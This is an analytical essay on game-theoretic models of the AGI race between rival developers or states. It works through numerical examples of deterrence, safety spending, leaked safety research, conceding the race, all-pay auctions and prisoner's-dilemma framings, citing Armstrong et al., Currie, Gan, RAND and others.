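An invented example with three speeds and two levels of safety illustrates the whole procedure. Each side pays 2 for low safety or 8 for high safety, and the follower's compute costs three times as much as the leader's.

| Speed | Cost to leader | Cost to follower | Survival with low safety | Survival with high safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
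| Medium | 5 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Fast | 10 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Winning is worth 100 times the survival probability and losing is worth 75 times that probability, so enmity is 0.25. To overtake, the follower must match the leader's speed, but it can choose its own safety level. At medium speed, high safety gives it 78 − 15 − 8 = 55 and low safety gives it 60 − 15 − 2 = 43, so it chooses high safety and its racing payoff is 55. The same calculation gives 71 at slow speed and 27 at fast speed.

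| Leader's choice | Follower's racing payoff | Follower's losing payoff | Follower's response | Leader's payoff if the follower stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, low safety | 71 | 52.5 | races | 66 |
| Slow, high safety | 71 | 63.75 | races | 75 |
| Medium, low safety | 55 | 45 | races | 53 |
| Medium, high safety | 55 | 58.5 | loses | 65 |
| Fast, low safety | 27 | 33.75 | loses | 33 |
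| Fast, high safety | 27 | 48.75 | loses | 47 |

At slow speed, the leader would need a survival probability of 71/75, or about 0.95, to deter the follower. High safety provides only 0.85, so no slow option works. At medium speed the leader needs 0.73, which rules out low safety but allows high. At fast speed it needs only 0.36, so low safety would be enough. But the leader prefers high safety there, because spending 6 more on safety raises the expected value of winning by 20, and under step 6 it takes the larger amount. The remaining options are medium speed with high safety, worth 65, and fast speed with high safety, worth 47, so a leader that wants to win picks medium speed with high safety.

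Neither lever alone would have deterred the follower. Going from slow-high to medium-high cuts the follower's racing payoff by 16, with 9 coming from more expensive compute and 7 from a lower chance of survival. It also cuts the losing payoff by 5.25, because the leader's own AGI becomes less safe. Speed helps deter the follower here only because it reduces the racing payoff more than the losing payoff. Going from medium-low to medium-high raises the losing payoff by 13.5 without changing the racing payoff.

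With no race, the leader would choose slow-high. Deterrence costs it 10 and lowers survival from 0.85 to 0.78.

Modest changes in enmity have a large effect on the outcome. If losing were worth 70 instead of 75, medium-high would give a losing follower 54.6, just short of the 55 it gets by racing. The leader would have to go fast, and survival would drop to 0.65. If losing were worth 84, slow-high would deter the follower and the race would do no damage. Cheaper compute for the follower has a similar effect to higher enmity. If its cost at medium speed fell from 15 to 11, racing would give the follower 59 and medium-high would no longer deter it. Currie concludes that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China and that rivals should try to reduce the enmity between them.

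### When the follower can use the leader's safety work

The safety lever depends on the assumption in Currie's proof that the leader's safety spending does not affect the follower's payoff from racing. This would be true of spending on guards or on tests of the leader's own system, but it is much less plausible for spending on research, because a rival can read and copy the findings.

Suppose that the 6 extra units spent on high safety in the grid produce findings that a racing follower can use without spending those units itself. At medium speed, the follower then gets high safety for 2 units instead of 8, and its racing payoff rises from 55 to 61. That is more than the 58.5 it gets from losing to a medium-high leader, so it races. Only the two fast options still deter, and the leader chooses fast-high. The leader's payoff falls from 65 to 47, and survival falls from 0.78 to 0.65. A partial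 leak is enough to cause this, because medium-high stops deterring the follower once the findings save it more than 3.5 of the 6 units.

In the grid, high safety still helps the leader on balance, because it adds 13.5 to the follower's payoff from losing and only 6 to its payoff from racing. A losing follower gets a share 1 − b of the benefit from any improvement in the leader's safety. If leaked safety research gives a racing follower more than that share of the improvement in its own AGI, extra safety makes a challenge more attractive. With b at 0.3, this happens when more than 70 per cent leaks. If all of it leaks, the result is the paradox in Armstrong et al.'s race model, where a more cautious leader is more likely to be challenged.

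Cheaper safety methods can cause trouble even without a leak. Suppose a technique raises survival to 0.95 but works only at slow speed. If a slow leader used it, the follower would get 71.25 by losing, just above the 71 it would get by racing without the technique. At a price of 20 for either side, the leader would buy it and earn 73, and the follower would stay behind. At a price of 15, the follower could use the technique itself and get 74 by racing, so a leader determined to win would have to return to medium-high speed, with survival of 0.78. This qualifies the draft's finding that easier safety research leads to better outcomes.

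Sharing safety findings may still be right if the follower is going to race anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates two countries developing AI in parallel, with the leader holding back to spend more on safety. If both carry on until their AI surpasses human scientists in every field, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 90 per cent. It drops to 35 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The simulation fixes the follower's path in advance, so it doesn't measure how much more likely sharing makes a race.

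The same paper describes an agreement that avoids the dilemma. Two countries pause capability work and do equal amounts of safety research, but the follower goes back to its own, weaker safety programme if the agreement breaks down. The research then makes cooperation safer without making a breakout safer. In Gan's example, the two can sustain a monitored pause for 25.5 months with this condition and 18.9 months without it. The condition seems easier to enforce for continuing help, such as joint testing, than for findings the other side has already read, because a country cannot unlearn them.

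A related worry is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. Making a given version safer reduces the danger from that version, but may also persuade a state to deploy it instead of a less powerful one. In its model, total risk can therefore rise, although beyond some level of safety every further improvement reduces it. That level is lower when enmity is high. Friendlier rivals need a bigger improvement in safety before they will use the more powerful version. Hostile rivals are more likely to be willing to use it already, so small improvements are less likely to change their choice and more likely to reduce total risk.

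Compensation need not cancel the whole benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs that choose their speeds at the same time. When the share of compute that every lab must devote to safety rises from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs raise the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all that remains. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 per cent. A reader commenting on *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that there is no offsetting effect if developers are already going as fast as they can.

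Safety progress that benefits everyone can discourage racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a common safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, whatever the two firms do. They also assume that a disaster would hit both firms and is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. But even in this model, both firms racing remains an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low enough, however close the speed of safety progress comes to the firms' own top speed. In the leader-follower grid, a follower that accepts losing builds nothing, so it cannot gain from the leader's findings by waiting. Shared safety work therefore lowers the cost of overtaking without changing the value of holding back.

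## When would the leader do better to let the follower win?

The analysis so far has assumed that the leader wants to win and chooses its best option from the deterring set. Currie argues in one step that the leader always prefers winning and therefore deters the follower. For the simpler of the two models, the draft proves this by holding the follower's AI use fixed. The stronger side can then win with less AI use than its rival, which lowers the risk, and it also gets the winner's consumption. The same reasoning supports Armstrong and colleagues' statement that the top team always wins. If enmity is 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the weaker team has settled on a safety level of 0.5, the stronger team can win with safety 0.6, for an expected payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.25 if it loses.

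The follower chooses in response to the leader, so the leader can't treat the follower's choice as fixed. It has to compare its best deterring strategy with its best *conceding* strategy, meaning one that lets the follower win. Neither Currie nor Armstrong and colleagues make this comparison. The figures below follow from the payoffs in their models but are not results from the papers.

### Conceding when caution costs speed

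In the race modelled by Armstrong and his co-authors, a leader that deters the follower gets a payoff of Δ/b, or 1 if the gap Δ is wide enough to deter the follower even when the leader chooses total safety. A leader that concedes gets a share 1 − b of the value of the follower's AI, so it wants the follower to be careful. The follower overtakes with a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. The leader should therefore choose s = 1, which leaves the follower at almost 1 − Δ and gives the leader a payoff of (1 − b)(1 − Δ).

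The two payoffs are equal when

Δ/b = (1 − b)(1 − Δ),

which gives the threshold

Δ = b(1 − b) / (1 + b(1 − b)).

With b = 0.5 this is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

| Gap Δ | Payoff from deterring | Payoff from conceding | Leader's choice | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | concedes | 0.9 |
| 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.405 | concedes | 0.81 |
| 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.395 | deters | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | deters | 0.6 |
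| 0.5 | 1.00 | not possible | deters at total safety | 1 |

At a gap of 0.1, everyone does far better if the leader concedes. The leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45, the follower's from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability of survival from 0.2 to 0.9. To win, the leader would have to take so much risk that victory would be worth little.

The table also qualifies the finding that a wider gap makes the race safer. Survival falls slowly as the gap widens toward 0.2, then halves because fighting becomes worthwhile for the leader. Survival doesn't return to 0.8 until the gap reaches 0.4. Helping a leader that is only slightly ahead could therefore do harm.

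The leader would do even better if it could leave the race. Even a totally safe leader forces the follower to give up Δ of safety to overtake it. With no rival, the follower would choose total safety, and the leader would get 1 − b. The threshold would then rise to b(1 − b), or 0.25 in the example.

### Conceding in Currie's models

In Currie's simple model, with enmity at 0.3 and a gap of 1.8, the leader's payoff from deterring the follower is about 4.9. If the leader instead stops near the social optimum, the follower overtakes it and wins, but the leader's payoff is higher, at about 6.35. The chance of survival is then about 64 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under deterrence.

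The leader concedes when the gap is below about 2.6 and deters the follower when it is above. Between 2.6 and 3.6, deterrence requires the leader to use more AI than is socially optimal. Above 3.6, the socially optimal amount is enough. If we restore the extra growth that the draft leaves out of the follower's payoff from racing, the leader has to sacrifice much more to deter the follower, and it concedes up to a gap of about 11. These results don't overturn Currie's equilibrium for the simple model, in which both sides choose at once, but they show that it doesn't carry over to a leader that moves first.

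In the speed-and-safety model the leader does move first, but the draft still assumes that it wants to win. This assumption is probably harmless at the baseline. Even if the follower were as safe as possible, losing would be worth no more to the leader than winning with a 63.7 per cent chance of survival. The leader can deter the follower while keeping the chance of survival at 71 per cent or more, and the extra safety spending costs little compared with the value of the future. A separate safety budget makes winning more attractive because the leader can then deter the follower without being reckless.

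In the hand-solved grid, though, the choice is close. Suppose the leader can withdraw and spend nothing. If it does, the follower goes slowly with high safety, and the survival probability is 0.85.

| Value of losing (winning = 100) | Best deterring choice | Payoff from deterring | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | fast, high safety | 47 | 59.5 |
| 75 | medium, high safety | 65 | 63.75 |
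| 80 | medium, high safety | 65 | 68 |
| 84 | slow, high safety | 75 | 71.4 |

Raising the loser's value from 75 to 80 makes conceding better for the leader than deterring the follower, and the probability of survival rises from 0.78 to 0.85. This works only if the leader saves its whole budget. If it kept running a slow, low-safety programme at a cost of 4, conceding would give the leader a payoff of 64, slightly less than deterring.

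Lower enmity doesn't always favour conceding, because it also makes the follower easier to deter. At 84, the leader can win at slow speed and has no reason to withdraw. At 70, it can deter the follower only by going fast, so it should let the follower win. It should also have withdrawn in the earlier example where its safety findings leaked, because withdrawing would have yielded 63.75 instead of 47.

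### Blockaded, deterred and accommodated entry

Economists have long studied the same choice for an established firm facing a rival that may enter its market. Ellison's 2022 MIT lecture slides, *Strategic Investment*, give three outcomes that the economist Joe Bain distinguished in 1956. Entry is *blockaded* if the rival stays out even when the firm ignores it. It is *deterred* if the firm keeps the rival out only by changing its plans. If that is impossible or too expensive, the firm *accommodates* entry and prepares to compete. In the race, these correspond to deterring at total safety, deterring with reduced safety, and conceding. The capability gap takes the place of the cost of entry. As that cost falls, the firm has to distort its plans more to keep the rival out, until it would rather let the rival in.

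*Uncertainty and entry deterrence* (Maskin, 1999) gives an example with the same structure. The price is 3 minus total output, and a firm pays 1 for each unit of capacity and 1 for each unit it produces. An entrant must build at least a minimum capacity, k0. The established firm can keep the entrant out by building 1 − k0, which makes entry just unprofitable and leaves the established firm a profit of k0(1 − k0). If it lets the entrant in, it earns 1/8, the same as the leader in Stackelberg's market. When k0 is 0.1, deterring entry would earn only 0.09, so the firm lets the entrant in. When k0 is 0.3, deterring entry earns 0.21, so the firm keeps the entrant out. Deterring becomes more profitable once k0 exceeds about 0.15, and above 0.5 the capacity that a monopolist would choose anyway is enough to keep the entrant out.

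In *A Model of Duopoly Suggesting a Theory of Entry Barriers* (Dixit, 1979), the leading firm's best choice may leave its rival inactive, but "entry prevention is not a prior constraint". The race models leave this out when they assume that the leader must win.

Economists took longer to explain why a rival should believe that the established firm would fight. *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* (Bagwell and Wolinsky, 2002) traces the argument. In early theories, a monopolist charged a low price to scare off entrants, but it had no reason to keep that price once a rival had entered. Michael Spence (1977) replaced the low price with capacity, which a firm can't easily get rid of. But Spence's firm threatened to use all its capacity after entry, even when using less would be more profitable.

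Dixit removed this empty threat in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a 1979 working paper published in a journal in 1980. Capacity deters a rival only if the firm would choose to use it after the rival enters. The firm has more reason to use capacity it has already paid for, because further output then costs less. Using Maskin's numbers, suppose the established firm plans to sell half a unit and the entrant sells a quarter. If the established firm still had to pay 2 for each unit, it would cut its output to 3/8, the same temptation that undermined the leader's commitment in Stackelberg's market. Once it has built the capacity, each unit costs only 1 more. It would then like to sell 7/8, so it uses all the capacity it has. Capacity above 1 would not deter entry, because the firm would leave it idle even if the entrant sold nothing.

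*Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, points out that capacity is never idle in Dixit's model. Idle capacity can deter entry, however, if demand is such that each firm produces more when its rival does, a result the notes credit to Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985).

Dixit's result suggests that data centres the leading AI developer has already paid for deter a rival more than a promise to build others. Running them is cheap compared with building them, so the rival should expect the leader to use them. A threat to abandon safety testing if the rival catches up is a weaker deterrent, unless the leader would actually want to do so then.

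Uncertainty makes deterrence less attractive. In Maskin's model, the established firm will leave some capacity unused if demand turns out to be low, so it has to build more to keep the rival out. Its profit from accommodating the rival stays the same when the uncertainty is small. Uncertainty has a similar effect in the race with b = 0.5. A leader that knows the gap is 0.25 gets 0.5 by deterring. If the gap is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.3, and only the follower knows which, the leader can get at most 0.4. Conceding gives the leader 0.375 on average in both cases.

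Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, argues that a leader can profitably shut out its rival only under unrealistic assumptions, including no market growth and no uncertainty about demand. Huberts, Dawid and colleagues (2015), in *Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment*, also doubt that an entrant will stay out forever. AI is growing fast and its future is uncertain, so these objections apply there too. But a leader in the race to AGI only needs to keep its rival out until it has built AGI itself, so temporary deterrence may be enough.

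### What conceding requires

A leader that concedes the race depends on the winner for everything it gets, whereas a firm that makes room for a new competitor keeps its own customers. Conceding is therefore harder to recommend in practice than it looks from the payoffs.

To concede, the leader has to promise not to re-enter, but it would have a strong reason to break that promise. At a gap of 0.1, the follower wins with a safety level just below 0.9. The leader could then retake the lead by lowering its own safety slightly below 1, which would raise its payoff from 0.45 to almost 1. A follower that expects this has no reason to treat the race as over. If the leader can't make the promise believable, it can't concede, and the threshold falls to zero. Data centres that made the leader's deterrence credible would also make its withdrawal harder to believe, since it could switch them back on.

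The leader also has to trust the follower to be as careful as the model predicts. Suppose it believes that the follower's AI is only t times as likely to work as the model implies, but is no easier or harder to deter. The threshold becomes

Δ = tb(1 − b) / (1 + tb(1 − b)).

With b = 0.5, halving the follower's chance of success lowers the gap below which the leader should concede from 0.2 to 0.11. At a gap of 0.1, the leader should therefore still concede unless it thinks the follower's chance is less than 44 per cent of what the model implies. Leaders may well be suspicious enough of a rival to think so.

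But a follower may be careless because it underestimates the danger, which also makes it harder to deter. Suppose the follower in Currie's simple model believes σ is 0.005 when it is really 0.01. At a gap of 1.8, the leader's payoff from conceding is then only about 4.8, because the follower uses far too much AI. The leader's payoff from deterring is about 1.4, because it has to use even more. The threshold rises from 2.6 to about 3.4. Distrusting the follower is therefore a good reason to win only if the leader can win without becoming as dangerous as the follower.

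Finally, losing has to be tolerable to the leader. In Armstrong et al.'s model, the leader never concedes if enmity, b, is 1, because the follower's success is then worth nothing to it. Below that level, more enmity makes losing worse, but it also forces the leader to be less safe if it wants to deter the follower. The threshold for conceding is therefore highest at b = 0.5 and falls to about 0.08 at both b = 0.1 and b = 0.9. At b = 0.1, the leader still concedes over most of the range of gaps where total safety fails to deter, but at b = 0.9 it concedes over less than a tenth of that range.

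The two sides may differ in enmity, a refinement that Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't pursue. The case for conceding is strongest when the leader's enmity is low and the follower's is high. If the leader's enmity is 0.1 and the follower's is 0.9, the leader should concede up to a gap of 0.45. If those values are swapped, it should concede only when the gap is below 0.01.

In Currie's simple model, higher enmity makes the leader concede more often. The threshold rises from 2.6 at b = 0.3 to about 12 at b = 0.9. Enmity in this model only reduces the loser's consumption, and AI makes the winner so rich that even a tenth of the winner's consumption is several times what people have today. This seems reasonable for a company that would lose a market. For a government that expects the winner to use AGI to conquer it, higher consumption would be no consolation, and the model of Armstrong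 and his co-authors, with b close to 1, is the better guide.

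## What changes if both sides choose at the same time?

In Armstrong and colleagues' published model of the race, all the teams choose their safety levels at the same time. Because no team moves first, there is no leader or follower, and the teams differ only in strength. Real teams might reach the resulting Nash equilibrium step by step, with each cutting its safety a little in response to a rival's last cut.

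### The published solution

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability are large compared with the advantage a team can get by skipping precautions. The solution depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because nobody knows how hard AI is to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth bs more to it than losing. But the cut also makes its AI less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

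s = µ/(bn),

or at total safety if that number is above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + b(n − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins with safety Δ/b, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The other teams don't matter. Averaging over the possible capabilities, with enmity at 0.5, gives these chances of disaster:

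| What each team knows | µ = 0.5, two teams | µ = 0.5, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 86% | 5% | 4% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams take risks then, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Greater enmity increases the danger in every case. Raising b from 0.5 to 1 changes the first column to 75, 83 and 83 per cent.

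Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that ignorance is safest on average. Knowing that a rival is close gives the strongest team a reason to rush, which they treat as an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. But a team that learns it is ahead by more than b can choose total safety. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later model of the same three cases, finds that information can also lower the risk when a team learns it is far behind.

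### Many equilibria when racing costs nothing

With two teams that know both capabilities, the published answer, Δ/b, is only one of many equilibria.

If b = 0.5 and Δ = 0.3, as before, and the weaker team has chosen a safety level of 0.1, the stronger team's best response is 0.4. The teams then tie, and the stronger team wins the tie. At 0.41 it would lose, and at 0.39 it would take a needless risk. The weaker team gets 0.2 by losing, but would get less than 0.1 by winning, because it would have to choose a safety level below 0.1. So neither team wants to change its choice.

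The same argument works for any safety level from Δ to Δ/b for the stronger team (or up to 1, if Δ/b exceeds 1), as long as the weaker team's level is exactly Δ lower. In this example, the range is 0.3 to 0.6. Below 0.3, the stronger team could be more careful without risking a loss, because the weaker team can't go below zero. Above 0.6, the weaker team would overtake. Both teams do best at 0.6, but they can end up at 0.3 if the stronger team expects a reckless rival.

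There is still good reason to expect 0.6. If the weaker team chooses 0.1 and the stronger team chooses 0.5, the weaker team wins and gets 0.1, when losing would have given it 0.25. Choosing 0.3 is never worse for the weaker team than choosing 0.1 and is sometimes better, so game theorists call 0.1 *weakly dominated*. If the weaker team avoids weakly dominated choices, only the published answer remains.

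Currie describes the equilibrium of the simple model as "clearly unique", but this is wrong for the same reason. In the example with an indifference point of 140, suppose the weaker side has chosen AI use of 201.8. The stronger side then has to choose 200 to win, and the weaker side accepts this because it prefers losing whenever its rival uses more than 140. The chance of survival is 14 per cent. The stronger side's AI use can be any level from 140 upwards in equilibrium, so the 25 per cent chance of survival in Currie's example is the best case. Even when the gap between the sides is wide enough that the socially optimal level of AI use would deter the weaker side, the stronger side may not choose that level. Ruling out weakly dominated choices would restore Currie's figure too, but the draft doesn't include that argument.

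A leader that moves first and commits to 0.6 gets the equilibrium in the range that is best for it, whatever it feared about its rival. This holds only if the leader wants to deter its rival. With b = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, simultaneous choice gives a survival probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and the stronger team always wins because it can beat any fixed choice by its rival and gain from doing so. With the same values, a leader moving first would concede, and the survival probability would be 0.9.

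### No stable choice when racing costs money

All of these equilibria depend on the weaker team staying right behind the stronger one. Doing so doesn't make it worse off, because a loser's safety level affects nobody. In the speed-and-safety model, by contrast, racing uses up money, so a side that expects to lose should spend nothing. Its rival then has no reason to hurry.

In the sequential solution to the hand-solved grid, with losing worth 75, the stronger side goes at medium speed with high safety and the weaker side is idle.

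1. Since the weaker side is idle, the stronger side would rather go slowly with high safety, which raises its payoff from 65 to 75.
2. Against a slow rival, the weaker side gets 71 by racing and 63.75 by staying idle, so it races.
3. The stronger side now gets 53.75 if it stays slow, because it has paid for a race that it loses. It would get 63.75 by withdrawing and 65 by returning to medium speed, so it speeds up.
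4. The weaker side is now paying for a race that it loses, and gets 44.5. It would get 55 by matching the higher speed and 58.5 by spending nothing, so it stops, and the cycle begins again.

No pair of definite choices is stable, so the grid has no equilibrium in *pure strategies*. Pure equilibria appear when enmity is lower. If losing is worth more than about 76.5, the stronger side withdraws at step 3, and in the only pure equilibrium the weaker side builds AGI. Above about 83.5, there are two pure equilibria, because either side is willing to stay idle while the other builds slowly.

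Economists study this kind of contest as an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the stronger bidder and 6 to the weaker one. If the weaker bidder knew its rival would bid 4, it would bid slightly more. If it knew its rival would bid 6, it would bid nothing, but then its rival would be wasting money. So if both bids were predictable, at least one bidder would do better by changing its own.

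In the solution, each bidder uses a *mixed strategy*, which gives a probability to each possible bid. A bidder will mix only between bids that give it the same expected payoff, so each side's probabilities must make the other side indifferent between the bids in its mix. Let F(x) be the chance that the stronger bidder bids less than x. The weaker bidder expects 6F(x) − x from bidding x. It gets 0 from bidding nothing, so the other bids in its mix must also give it 0, which means F(x) = x/6. The stronger bidder is therefore equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 6.

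The stronger bidder can guarantee a profit of 4 by bidding 6, so any other bid it makes must also yield 4 on average. If G(x) is the chance that the weaker bidder bids x or less, then 10G(x) − x = 4, and G(x) = (4 + x)/10. Since G(0) = 0.4, the weaker bidder stays out 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 6. It wins 30 per cent of the time and spends 1.8 on average, so its expected profit is zero. The stronger bidder spends 3 on average and has an expected profit of 4. This fits the general result in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) that the stronger bidder earns the difference between the two values and the weaker bidder earns nothing.

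The same paper reviews a version in which both bidders value the prize equally but one has a head start. If the head start is worth at least as much as the prize, nobody bids and the equilibrium is pure. If it is smaller, only a mixed equilibrium exists. The race is similar in that a wide enough gap lets the stronger side act as if it had no rival. Randomising can also occur when bids come in discrete steps. In some of the cases that *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (2023) solves, the weaker side sometimes bids zero and otherwise chooses among even numbers with equal probability.

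The method also works for the grid. In one equilibrium, the stronger side goes slowly 66 per cent of the time and at medium speed 34 per cent, always with high safety. The weaker side is idle 53 per cent of the time and otherwise builds slowly with high safety. It wins 31 per cent of the time. The stronger side's expected payoff is 65, the same as when it commits first to medium speed, and the weaker side's is 62, up from 58.5 in the sequential game. Average survival is about 0.83, compared with 0.78 there, because the stronger side sometimes goes slowly instead of always choosing medium speed.

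The probabilities are more naturally read as describing how uncertain each side is about the other's plans, since no government is likely to choose its AI budget at random.

An AGI race also differs from the standard auction because effort changes what the prize is worth. Betto and Thomas (2021), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, allow for this and prove that a two-player contest still has a unique equilibrium, in mixed strategies, in which at most one side expects a profit. That side can be the one with higher costs, so lowering its costs may hurt it. Their theorem doesn't cover the race models here because it assumes the loser gets nothing from the prize, whereas the loser of an AGI race shares in the winner's success or disaster.

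### A rival that spends nothing

In the sequential game, a follower that accepts losing spends nothing, but the leader still can't go slow, because the follower would then race. In the grid, the leader therefore goes at medium speed and spends 10 to deter a rival that has no AGI programme.

When both sides choose at once, the weaker side can't influence the stronger one through the prospect of a response, because it has nothing to respond to. It has to be making an effort already, or at least seem likely to be. In the grid it spends 14 nearly half the time. Its behaviour also differs in the race where effort is free. To hold the stronger team at a safety level of 0.6, a weaker team choosing simultaneously has to be at 0.3. If it chose total safety, so would its rival. In the sequential race, the follower can choose total safety without changing the leader's level, because the leader has already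 chosen 0.6.

A rival's inactivity is therefore weak evidence that the leader faces no competitive pressure. Heavy spending by both sides looks more like a simultaneous contest than a leader-follower one, although companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to spend on AI.

### More firms, more speed

In most recent models with simultaneous choice, extra speed improves a side's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This agrees with most of the 2013 results, but the mechanism is different. In the 2013 model, the number of teams affects how far each will cut safety to win, while in the newer model it affects how the whole industry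 divides a fixed pool of resources between safety and speed.

Firms also expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's "suicide region", but it results from the number of competitors rather than the size of the disaster.

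Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources are more likely to help when there are few firms, which can then put resources into safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power is therefore not always safer, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

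Caution has the opposite effect in this model from the one it has in the leader-follower race. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and everyone may be better off. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, a more cautious leader invites a challenge. The likely reason is that a slower opponent gives a firm more time, and so less need to hurry, when winning is a matter of chance, but is easier to beat when a fixed amount of extra speed guarantees victory. Which assumption is better depends on how well each side can tell what it would take to win. Some uncertainty seems more realistic for a technology that nobody has built before.

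Gan acknowledges that competition lowering safety spending is a familiar result, then tries to measure how much spending falls in a contest among three labs.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. If the AGI race has this structure, each side has a reason to cheat on an agreement to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* calls the claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma central to the case for racing, and objects to it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the claim. It quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 dismissed hopes of an international treaty on safety as "fanciful".

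A small model from the research organisation RAND shows what the disagreement depends on. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

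With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.25, a country's expected payoffs are:

| | Other country: baseline | Other country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 7 | 5.5 − c |
| **Accelerated** | 8.5 − c | 7 − c |

If the other country accelerates, accelerating is better by 1.5 whatever the danger, because c is in both payoffs (Tan's cancellation effect again). If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating is better only if c is below 1.5. The general threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in a country's chance of winning times the advantage of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below this threshold and a *coordination game* with two equilibria if c is above it. In the coordination game, both countries prefer the equilibrium where neither accelerates, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

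Moving first would help only in the coordination game. Abraham and colleagues mention sequential moves as a possible extension but don't solve that version. If c is 2 and the leader visibly commits to the baseline, the follower gets 7 by keeping to the baseline and 6.5 by accelerating, so it keeps to the baseline too. If c is 1, accelerating gives the follower 7.5 instead of 7, so it accelerates. The leader expects this and accelerates too, as it would if both sides chose at the same time.

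Repeated play can help sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress before then. Suppose they agree to accelerate forever if either cheats. A cheat then gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before the other country responds. With c at 1, and ordinary returns that don't depend on the pace, the paper's formula implies that restraint can last if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below two thirds. A round is the time it takes a country to notice cheating and respond, so good monitoring makes restraint easier. If countries can't respond to cheating, restraint can last only if the baseline pace earns higher ordinary returns than accelerating alone.

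The threshold also depends on what is assumed to happen during a pause. Suppose no AGI arrives if both sides stop, and a side that continues alone is certain to build it. That side gains W if its AGI is safe and loses D in a catastrophe, which has probability P. It does better by stopping if PD is greater than (1 − P)W. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, stopping is better at any risk above 10 per cent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this result, because neither side loses the race if both stop. In RAND's model it does matter, since one country will build AGI even if both keep to the baseline. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether an agreement would stop AGI or only slow it down.

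Racing remains an equilibrium at any level of danger in both of these calculations. Other models have a third outcome, in which enough danger makes racing irrational even against a rival that races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game with this outcome. If its players must be either always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when the maximum private risk is below about 52 per cent. Above 92 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and in between either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three ranges. The risk doesn't cancel out in these models because a player can lower its own exposure to it. In the experiment each player's risk is private, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leading firm sets the level of danger and can reduce it by waiting.

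When the sides are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Roussel and colleagues divide their race into four "worlds". In the first, both countries pause; in the second, both race; and in the third, either of those outcomes is stable. In the fourth, the stronger country pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. The prisoner's dilemma applies in only part of the world where both race, which is most likely when the countries are nearly level.

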